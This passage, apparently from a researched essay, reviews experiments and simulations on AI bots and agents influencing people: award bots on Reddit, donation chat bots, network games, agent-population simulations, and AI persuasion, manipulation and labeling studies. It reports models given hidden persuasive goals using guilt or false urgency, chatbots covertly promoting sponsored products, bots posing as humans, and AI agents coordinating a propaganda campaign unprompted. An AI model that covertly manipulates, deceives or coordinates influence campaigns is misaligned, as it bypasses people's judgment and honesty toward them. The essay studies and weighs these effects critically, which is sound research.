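These p-values are uncorrected. If researchers make enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust for this but dropped the adjustment because the results were mostly null or negative. Under their original method, even counting only the eight comparisons against the control group, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The p-value for the drop in activity after the bot's lottery awards is above that threshold, so the drop may well be a fluke. Oda and colleagues say the same of the one positive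 effect on activity around the recipients, which was that their later contributions got more votes if an apparent human had praised their morals.

The "human" accounts were also automated. The same software gave awards from both kinds of account and assigned the reasons at random, so nobody had judged the recipient's logic or integrity. The experiment therefore compares a labeled bot with an unlabeled one. The message that seemed to do harm was the most honest one, in which a declared bot said that the post had been drawn at random. The message that seemed to help came from a bot posing as a person and offered insincere praise. An agent that kept whichever messages raised the numbers could switch from the honest message to the deceptive one because of differences this small, even if they were only noise.

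An earlier Reddit experiment, with about three times as many people per condition, found that anonymous awards did increase people's activity. Reddit has since replaced its award system. The new experiment may have been too small, but Oda and colleagues thought it would be wrong to collect more data when the awards seemed to bring no benefit. They had their university's approval but not the users' consent, and planned to explain the experiment afterward in a public post. Reddit has become warier of bots since the covert experiment on its r/ChangeMyView forum, and it quietly blocked two of the "human" accounts after six months.

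The researchers also considered adding a public comment to each award, but dropped the idea because GPT-4's comments were generic and repetitive. Current models could probably write adequate ones, so the null result applies to a badge and a one-line message, not to bots that can hold a conversation.

### Five artificial peers and a charity

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, tested such bots on charitable donations. They paid 29 participants $5 each and let them give any part of it to Save the Children. Each participant chose an amount, discussed donating with five bots that used GPT-4 and scripted arguments, and then chose again. Thirteen participants talked to bots whose profiles resembled their own in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, while the other 16 talked to bots with different identities.

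The mean gift rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the bots resembled the participant, and from $0.16 to $0.38 when they didn't. The percentage increases are large, but the first amounts to about $10.50 in total from eight people, and the second to about $3.50 from four.

No group chose twice without talking to bots. Some of the increase could come from being asked a second time, or from the bots' arguments about children's welfare, rather than from a sense that everyone else was giving. The comparison between similar and dissimilar bots is better because participants were assigned to them at random, but it's fragile with so few people. Feng and colleagues report that significantly more people raised their gift with similar bots (8 of 13) than with dissimilar ones (4 of 16), but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The researchers call the work preliminary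 and note that it covers only one short conversation.

Four participants, two in each condition, wrote that they had felt pressured to donate. One explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same," even though participants knew that the group was artificial. On a questionnaire, people who talked to similar bots also reported more peer pressure than those who talked to dissimilar ones.

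In a second experiment, reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five bots. The bots presented the same content in each case, which helps separate the effect of their number from the effect of what they said. Several bots shifted opinions more than one did and created more pressure to agree. Five bots were no more persuasive than three, and more people moved away from the bots' position when there were five.

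Song and colleagues point out that anyone can create several bots from the same source of data, so the number of bots that agree is not evidence that they are right. Five bots running on one model are like one person repeating himself, but the participants still responded to how many bots agreed.

This is a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden. A blood service could announce that five bots will talk to a resident, give each bot the same age and occupation as hers, and still make her feel outnumbered. On Klenk's account this would probably be manipulative, since the service would make the bots resemble her to increase donations and not because the resemblance shows her any reason to donate.

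### How much difference a label made

The experiments differ in whether people knew about the bots, what the bots changed, and whether anyone else felt the effects. The bots did not change what people earned for a given choice in any of the experiments, although a Reddit award is itself a small reward.

| Experiment | Did people know about the bots? | What the bots changed | Effect on third parties |
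|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring game | Only in a follow-up | The choices facing their neighbors | Shorter deadlocks between people without a bot neighbor |
| Cooperation game | Only in an extra condition | Ties between people | More cooperation across the group |
| Twitter hashtags | No | How many people seemed to share a message | Not measured |
| Reddit awards | For half of the awards | Recognition for a post | Little or none |
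| Charity chat | Yes | What the group seemed to expect | Not measured |

In the follow-up to the coloring game, a label showed players which of their neighbors were bots but didn't disclose that the bots sometimes moved at random. Groups took 153 seconds with labeled bots, compared with 103 with unlabeled ones. (The supplement lists both figures as means, but the second is a median.) The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots help even when people know about them. But with only 20 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown. If the figures are taken at face value, the label removed about 50 of the 129 seconds that the bots had saved.

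In the cooperation game, cutting ties to non-cooperators still worked when people knew which neighbors were bots and which suggestions came from them. Labels made no significant difference in a game about sharing wealth either, according to *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (2023), although groups with bots that returned favors ended up slightly richer on average when the bots were labeled.

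Only one of these experiments directly tested whether a label's effect was close to zero. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three, each with a bot that they described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens.

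It also made no significant difference whether the bot contributed everything or nothing. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. Because the bot had almost no influence, the experiment could hardly show whether labeling a bot weakens its influence. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the result may not hold where people can see what each member does, as they could if bots posted under their own names in a town's online groups.

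When people deal with an AI one to one, they seem to respond to how it behaves as well as to being told it is an AI. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), participants exchanged messages with a partner before deciding whether to cooperate, and knew whether the partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair machines about as often as with humans, but less often with selfish machines and with those that always cooperated. People may see a machine that always cooperates as one they can exploit.

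Labeling a bot as a bot seems to reduce its effect least when its usefulness doesn't depend on who is behind it. A suggestion to cut a tie saves a player the same amount of money whether it comes from a person or a program. Thanks and praise, however, matter partly as signs that somebody noticed, and Reddit users were more willing to answer an account that seemed human. This interpretation rests on a few very different experiments and doesn't address whether a label weakens a written argument.

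For the blood drive, it would mean that the service loses little by labeling a bot that reports a shortage or helps someone find an appointment, but a lot by labeling one that claims to have donated, because the label would make that claim obviously false. In the second case, the label removes influence that the bot got by lying.

### Effects on people the bots never contacted

The two games by Shirado and Christakis show that a few bots can change how people treat each other. In the single-bot version of the cooperation game, the bot gradually moved to the edge of the network while people kept up the cooperation themselves. Such changes can also be harmful. In the coloring game, bots with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, which prolonged deadlocks, and very random bots made people across the network more erratic.

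People may also carry habits from playing with bots into how they treat humans. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people first played repeatedly with a programmed partner. They became less cooperative if it always defected and more cooperative if it copied their last move, and the study reports that such experiences affect how people then treat other humans. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, people who had contributed more to the shared pot were more likely to cooperate in a later one-on-one game, whether or not their group had included a supposed AI.

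Outside the games, the evidence is much weaker. Oda and colleagues looked for a ripple effect by counting the votes and replies that recipients' later posts attracted from other users, and found almost none. The Twitter team recorded retweets by the bots' followers but not how people who saw those retweets responded. So none of these experiments has shown that bots can start a prosocial behavior that spreads from person to person in a real community, which an agent would have to do to get from 200 seeds to 400 extra donors.

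## Simulations of populations that include AI agents

In a simulation, researchers can follow a behavior through a whole community for as long as they like, then start again with twice as many bots. But something has to stand in for the people, whether a set of equations, real people's past survey answers, or a language model playing a part. A simulation can show what would happen if people behaved like their stand-ins, so its trustworthiness depends mostly on whether real people behave that way.

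### Bots that reward cooperation

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, ask how many bots it takes to steer a population toward cooperation. They use the donation game, in which each player either cooperates or defects. A cooperator gives up c for each neighbor, and the neighbor gains a larger benefit b. A defector gives up nothing. Two cooperators each gain b − c, while two defectors gain nothing, but a player always saves c by defecting, whatever the neighbor does.

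The model uses equations to represent people, each of whom has k ties and occasionally copies a neighbor's strategy, slightly preferring neighbors who earn more. Nearly all the time, either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and Fu and colleagues count cooperation as favored if it prevails more than half the time. Without bots, that requires b/c to be greater than k. If c/b = 0.4, then b/c is 2.5, so defection usually wins when everyone has four ties.

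Now suppose bots take over a random share p of the positions in the network. Reciprocating bots treat each neighbor as that neighbor treats them, so a cooperator gains b − c from them and a defector gains nothing. The smallest share that favors cooperation is

p = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1) = (0.4 × 4 − 1) / 3 = 20%.

Rearranging the formula shows that cooperation is favored when b(1 + (k − 1)p) is greater than ck. A cooperator incurs the cost on all four ties, which comes to 1.6b. Cooperators tend to end up next to each other, which in this model returns about one benefit even without bots. Each bot among the other three neighbors returns another. With 20% bots, the cooperator can expect 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 benefits and breaks even.

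Neutral bots, which do nothing, can also favor cooperation because they reduce the number of ties between people. The minimum share of neutral bots is ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1)), or 50% in this example. If two people share a tie and half of each person's three other ties go to bots, each has 2.5 human ties on average, which equals b/c.

Adding bots increases cooperation only up to a point. People in the basic model copy only other people, so someone with a single human neighbor copies that neighbor however little they earn, and rewards for cooperating no longer affect the choice. Bots also keep cooperators apart and leave some defectors with no cooperator to copy. With c/b = 0.4 and four ties, the formula for long-run cooperation peaks when reciprocating bots hold about half of all positions, or neutral bots about 70%, and then falls toward an even split between cooperation and defection.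 Even that split is better than the result without bots, where defection is favored. The formula is less reliable in this range, and the simulations depart from it once bots outnumber people. In simulations where helping required less sacrifice (c/b of about 0.29), cooperation peaked with 40% to 50% bots.

These are very large numbers for a town. The blood service would need 2,500 bots to make up 20% of a network that includes 10,000 residents, and about one bot per resident for the best result.

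Some evidence from real players also counts against the model. In Shirado and Christakis's game, bots that copied a person's last move failed to sustain cooperation. One bot per person may have been too few, or people may not imitate their higher-earning neighbors as the equations assume. Fu and colleagues accept that real people may change strategies differently. Their model gives good reason to expect that more bots won't always be better, but I wouldn't take the 20% figure as a guide to any real community.

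The two kinds of bot also raise different moral questions. A reciprocating bot changes the benefits of cooperating, which is closer to an incentive than to persuasion, and it works even if everyone knows it is a bot. Neutral bots raise cooperation by replacing people in the network, so the gain comes from giving everyone fewer human contacts. Neither mechanism applies easily to blood donation, where the person who benefits is usually a stranger and a bot can give little back except thanks.

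### AI agents that adopt more readily than people

AI agents may also affect how a behavior spreads by making choices for people. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) compared the adoption thresholds of language models with those of people. The study started from two surveys, with 277 and 284 usable participants. Participants chose between energy policies in one survey and messaging apps in the other. Each option came with a list of features and the share of the participant's peers who already supported or used it.

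The choices reveal how much someone values the features and how much they value company. The threshold is

τ = (U₀ − U) / γ,

where U₀ is the value of changing nothing, U is the value of the option's features, and γ is the extra value if all of the person's peers have adopted. If keeping the old app is worth 3, the new one is worth 2 and having everybody on it would add 4, the person switches once (3 − 2)/4 = 25% of their peers have.

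Five language models then took the same surveys, playing each participant based on details such as age, education and income. In both surveys, all five models had lower thresholds than the people did. All five also gave more weight to peers than people did in the app survey, as did four of the five in the policy survey.

| Who answered | Weight on peers' support in the policy survey |
|---|---|
| People | 13.0% |
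| GPT-3.5 | 51.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8% |

Feng and colleagues then assigned the thresholds at random to positions in 18 friendship networks of American school students, recorded in 1994–95. When GPT-3.5 agents filled 20% of positions and 1% of positions were chosen at random as seeds, an energy policy got 1.14 times as much support as in a network of people only, and a messaging app got 2.22 times as many users. Adoption rose with each of the five models and with all four ways of choosing seeds. The newest of these models dates from 2025, and current models could have different thresholds.

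The totals include AI agents that adopt, so the effect on people is hard to judge. Suppose half of the people support a policy with or without agents in the network, and 85% of the agents support it. Support in the mixed network is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 85% = 57%, which is 1.14 times 50%, although no person has changed their mind. This could explain the app figure only if fewer than about one in seven people would have switched in the network without agents.

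The simulated people are based on survey data, which is better than assuming a rule for how people copy their neighbors. But the surveys asked about hypothetical choices, and friendships among teenagers in the 1990s may not reflect who influences whom over an energy policy. The simulation also assumes that people give an AI agent's choice the same weight as a friend's. If agents were labeled as AI, people might give their choices less weight, or more if they trust algorithms.

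The amplifier effect is more limited for the blood drive because an AI agent, which can switch its owner to a new messaging app, can't give blood. It could add to the apparent number of donors only by claiming to have donated, as the bots do in version D.

### How many agents it takes and what happens when they leave

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated online debates in which AI agents argued against the majority view. The 200 simulated people were also language models, each with a profile based on a real Reddit user's past positions and how often that user had changed them.

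In a debate about abortion, 5 or 20 agents made no detectable difference. An effect appeared with 40 and grew with 80 and 160. Other results suggest that this apparent threshold depends on how much of the agents' writing people see. When 80 agents posted only in every eighth round, their effect nearly vanished. In a smaller group of 50, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share holding its view from 10% to 43%. The effect also varied greatly by topic. Eighty agents raised opposition to capitalism by 33 percentage points but opposition to feminism by only half a point.

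He and colleagues also removed the 80 agents partway through the 50 rounds of the abortion debate. When the agents left after round 10, opinion soon mostly reverted, ending about 1 point from where it would have been without them. When they left after round 20, some of the shift remained. When they left after round 30, the shift was 5.5 points, the same as if they had stayed. In the main experiment, 80 agents shifted opinion on the same topic by 12.5 points, so the exact sizes of these effects don't seem very stable.

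The researchers checked how closely the simulated users kept to the positions in their profiles, and the users scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for a baseline. This check didn't test whether the real Reddit users would have changed their minds after reading the agents' posts, which is the more important question.

A shift can also outlast its cause. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, put 30 copies of a small language model in a network and asked them whether to accept claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually increased the share of members who would never give up the claim, then reduced it to zero. Once all the members believed the claim, they all kept believing it. Timing probably explains the difference from the early reversals in the Reddit simulation, because here the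 pressure continued until everyone agreed.

If this happened in a town, it would matter for judging a campaign. Organizers would have to keep the bots running if their influence faded without them, which would give residents more time to notice. If the influence lasted, the organizers could remove the bots early, what remained would look like the town's own opinion, and shutting down a deceptive campaign wouldn't undo its effect.

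Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, give a further reason to doubt that there is one critical number. Their populations of language models play a game much like the one in which human groups switched names when about 25% of members were confederates. They used a mathematical model of large populations, based on the language models' choices, to measure how large a committed minority must be to replace one agreed word with another. In one population, 3% was enough to move everybody from one word to a second, but moving them back took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed minority, and others were impossible however large the minority was.

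Moving the population to a third word first sometimes took a smaller minority than pushing for the target word directly. Fewer than 10% of these two-step routes reduced the total effort, but an agent that tries many approaches could accidentally find one that does. In a blood drive, the equivalent might be making donor registration normal before asking anyone to donate. That seems harmless if residents know the request to donate is coming, and less so if the organizers conceal it.

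Flint and colleagues, like Banerjee and Moghaddas, study language models as AI agents rather than as stand-ins for people. The results are therefore more trustworthy as findings about those models, most of them small, but they provide little evidence about people.

### Agents that knew their teammates

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a political campaign on a site like Twitter. Ten AI agents had instructions to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 users were also language models, with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

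In the first condition, the ten agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and agree on a strategy. Nobody told them how to coordinate in any condition.

| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Held meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
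| Share of possible ties between teammates in use | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were supported each other almost as much as agents that held meetings. One agent's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it and another re-share could bring it a wider audience. The effect on ordinary users was smaller. They re-shared more of the campaign's posts but didn't comment more, and the audience didn't become more varied.

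Each condition had only three runs, although the team later found consistent results with 500 agents, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). The evidence of coordination is more convincing because the ten campaigners really were AI agents. The evidence about the public's response is weaker because language models simulated the public too, and using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it.

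A blood service that ran ten bots in the town's online groups might easily give each one a list of the others to stop them from repeating each other. These results suggest that the bots could then start boosting each other's posts without being told to, making support for the drive look wider than it is. Labeling the bots would help, but residents would also need to know that the ten accounts belonged to one campaign.

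### Defenses against a dominant voice

Orlando and colleagues suggest that platforms could catch such campaigns by looking for accounts that act together, for example by re-sharing the same posts or quickly reinforcing one another. Individual posts may look ordinary. The Reddit simulation suggests that a platform would have to act quickly, before the new opinion can persist without the agents.

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of varying what people talk about, which they could do for themselves. Its 50 simulated people, represented by equations, gossip about how honest the others are and update their opinions by a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. One of them is a manipulator that always lies and tries to appear honest to everyone. It praises itself to large audiences.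 In private it looks for dishonest individuals and flatters them so that they will speak well of it, in effect picking as seeds the people most willing to lie on its behalf.

Normally, the simulated people preferred to discuss whichever member they had heard most about, so they kept talking about the manipulator. In networks with tight groups and a few links between them, the others often came to believe that it told the truth more than 95% of the time. An equally dishonest member without the strategy was typically rated at about 40%. When everybody else chose topics at random, the manipulator's rating fell to around 10%. It was still at the center of the network, but the others had learned enough about one another to judge whose praise to trust. Even when only a quarter of them varied their topics, the manipulator did worse, and those who varied their topics benefited most.

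The defense makes sense, but the test includes only one liar and one topic, people's honesty. The model has no honest campaigner, so it doesn't test whether varied conversation would also drown out a true warning about a blood shortage. The defense also offers no obvious protection against version E, where the agent tells no lies.

### Language models as stand-ins for residents

Language models can misrepresent people in opposite ways. Feng and colleagues warn that simulations that use them may overestimate how far a behavior spreads, because the models respond too readily to their peers. But in a pilot for *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), which simulates two rival campaigns, the models disagreed too little. When they could choose their own opening opinions, all of them hedged, and the measured polarization was zero.

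Small errors of this kind can build up. In one run of that simulation, 30 simulated people produced 1,020 opinions, alongside at most 50 campaign messages, so the models were mostly reacting to each other. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulator for AI-run influence campaigns, records what appeared in each simulated user's feed and where it came from. This can help researchers trace why a simulated opinion changed, but they still need data from real people to find out whether a human would have reacted the same way.

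The blood service's agent could rehearse its campaign on a simulated town before contacting anyone. If the simulated residents gave as much weight to their peers as GPT-3.5 did in the policy survey, surrounding people with apparent donors would seem more effective than explaining the shortage. The agent could then start the real campaign with a preference for social pressure learned from other language models.

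## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion and disclosure

Tens of thousands of real people, mostly in paid online surveys, have chatted with language models instructed to change their minds. These experiments give a fairly good idea of how the blood service's agent could affect one person who agrees to talk to it, but they don't test whether that person would then influence anyone else.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

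The hardest test so far comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

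The human persuaders were 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
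|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The advantage would probably be smaller over the phone, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

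The fourth experiment is the closest to a blood drive. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and such facts are a real reason to donate.

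The canvassers were typing rather than talking, which probably put them at a disadvantage. Much of the AI's lead also came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That figure is more relevant to a blood service, because blood donors can't increase the size of their donation the way people giving money can. Giving up part of a small windfall is also much easier than spending an hour at a donation center.

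### Changing minds and getting people to act

An agent that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers tested different models and instructions, and the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

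Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for signatures raised signing by 23.7 points and let the model combine the other seven, which included emotional appeals, anticipated regret and small commitments that lead to larger ones. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

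Most residents probably approve of blood donation already, so the agent's task would be closer to getting signatures than to changing minds. Helping people plan when and how they would act was one of the most effective strategies, raising signing by 21.2 points, nearly as much as the combination. It is also one of the least objectionable, since an agent that helps a willing resident find a free hour on Thursday isn't obviously bypassing her judgment.

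### Older comparisons and the value of personal appeals

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied much more between studies than chance would explain.

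This conflicts less with the debater experiments than it seems to. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of the studies used GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons also involved a single written message. A human author can spend hours filling such a message with facts, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage there.

Conversation makes AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that a chat with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the models information about the person, such as age, politics or reasons for their current view, increased the shift by only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly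 more persuasive than a generic one.

These results weaken the practical case for version E's search for the right appeal to each resident. However, the experiments mostly tailored messages to a profile, whereas version E's agent learns from how a resident responded to earlier attempts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a method closer to version E's. For each reply, the model drafted at least 12 candidates, a second model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points with openly available models but only about 0.6 with commercial ones. Optimizing replies can therefore help an agent, but by much less than having the conversation does.

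### Fading effects and unreliable facts

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for candidates in the US, Canadian and Polish elections, and about a third of the change in voters' preferences lasted more than a month.

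In September 2026, five to ten months after the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This fading matters little for a single blood drive if the agent books an appointment for the same week, but the agent would have to keep having these conversations if a town wants 8% of its adults to donate every year.

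The factual claims that make AI persuasive are not always true. In the 2025 policy experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. According to a commentary on the election experiments quoted in Nature Asia (2025), models can spread inaccuracies even when explicitly told to be truthful. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of solid ones.

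Participants in the debater experiments were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. A blood service therefore can't count on residents to catch a false statement about the risks of donating. It would have to check the agent's claims itself or limit the agent to facts that the service's medical staff have approved.

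### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

None of these experiments separates good reasons from manipulation, but the Google DeepMind evaluation was designed to do so. In it, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and nutritional supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in every conversation. In half of the chats, the model was also told to use manipulative cues, and in the other half it was told not to deceive. The eight cues included guilt, fear and false urgency.

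For each subject, the researchers measured whether people's views became stronger, whether they switched sides, whether they agreed to a further step such as signing a petition, and whether they put some of their bonus money behind their choice.

In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. But the instructions had little effect on participants. On policy, both kinds of chat changed more views than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two kinds of chat. Akbulut and colleagues report a clear advantage for the manipulative instructions on only two of the 12 outcomes, strengthening people's investment preferences and getting them to switch supplements.

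People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

Both versions of the model hid their goal, so the experiments suggest that guilt and false urgency add little to a one-sided campaign with a hidden goal. We can't infer from these results how well a campaign for the blood drive would do if it disclosed its goal.

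Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their PUPPET dataset contains conversations in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either prosocial or harmful, such as making a lonely person dependent on it. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a significant but weak correlation (0.14).

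This supports the view that a conversation can look manipulative and have no effect, or look harmless and have a large one. It's weaker evidence that manipulative tactics don't work, because the main measure counted belief changes both toward and away from what the model was promoting. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs only immediately after the chat.

A shopping experiment gives some reason to think that subtler tactics do work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a search engine or a chatbot. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

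| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

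The chatbots rarely made things up. The tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues didn't randomize these tactics, so the link may not be causal, but selective emphasis plausibly caused much of the effect. None of DeepMind's eight cues would reliably detect selective emphasis. It also resembles version C when the labeled bots report only the good news.

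Guilt, fear and false urgency seem to add little when an AI tries to change opinions. The factual claims were one-sided and some were false, so it would be too generous to credit the persuasion to honest reasons. Other tactics may add more when the aim is action, although in the petition experiment facts alone achieved about two-thirds of the effect of the best combination. A blood service that gave up emotional pressure would probably lose some donors but keep most of them.

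### Labels that identify an AI

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference to how much it persuades. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some saw a label saying an expert AI had written it, others saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

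Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which people liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled that way. People can dislike a message or rate it as unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

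Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot argued for a policy, mainly with facts, and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably made little difference because almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterward, 98% to 99% in every group said so.

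This result can't be applied to version D, where residents would not already know that the neighbors posting about their donations were bots.

### Disclosing the aim and the method

A third group in the same experiment saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. The shift in opinion fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants also thought of more counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

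Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have objected to learning that someone wanted to persuade them, or that the chatbot had been told to hide it. A blood service that never told its chatbot to hide this would have no such instruction to reveal, so it might lose less by disclosing. The election experiments are consistent with this. Their participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and it still changed their preferences.

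In the bookshop, by contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Many people apparently saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. The labels also didn't disclose that the chatbot was talking down the alternatives. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share who preferred their book to a $1 bonus dropped by about 5 points, even among people who had already seen the labels.

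### Defaults and other nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or greatly changing their costs. A common kind is the default, which takes effect unless the person chooses otherwise. For example, an employer could book every employee a donation appointment that they can cancel with one click. The review *Nudgeability* describes a widespread belief that nudges work only "in the dark", because people who notice one will resist it.

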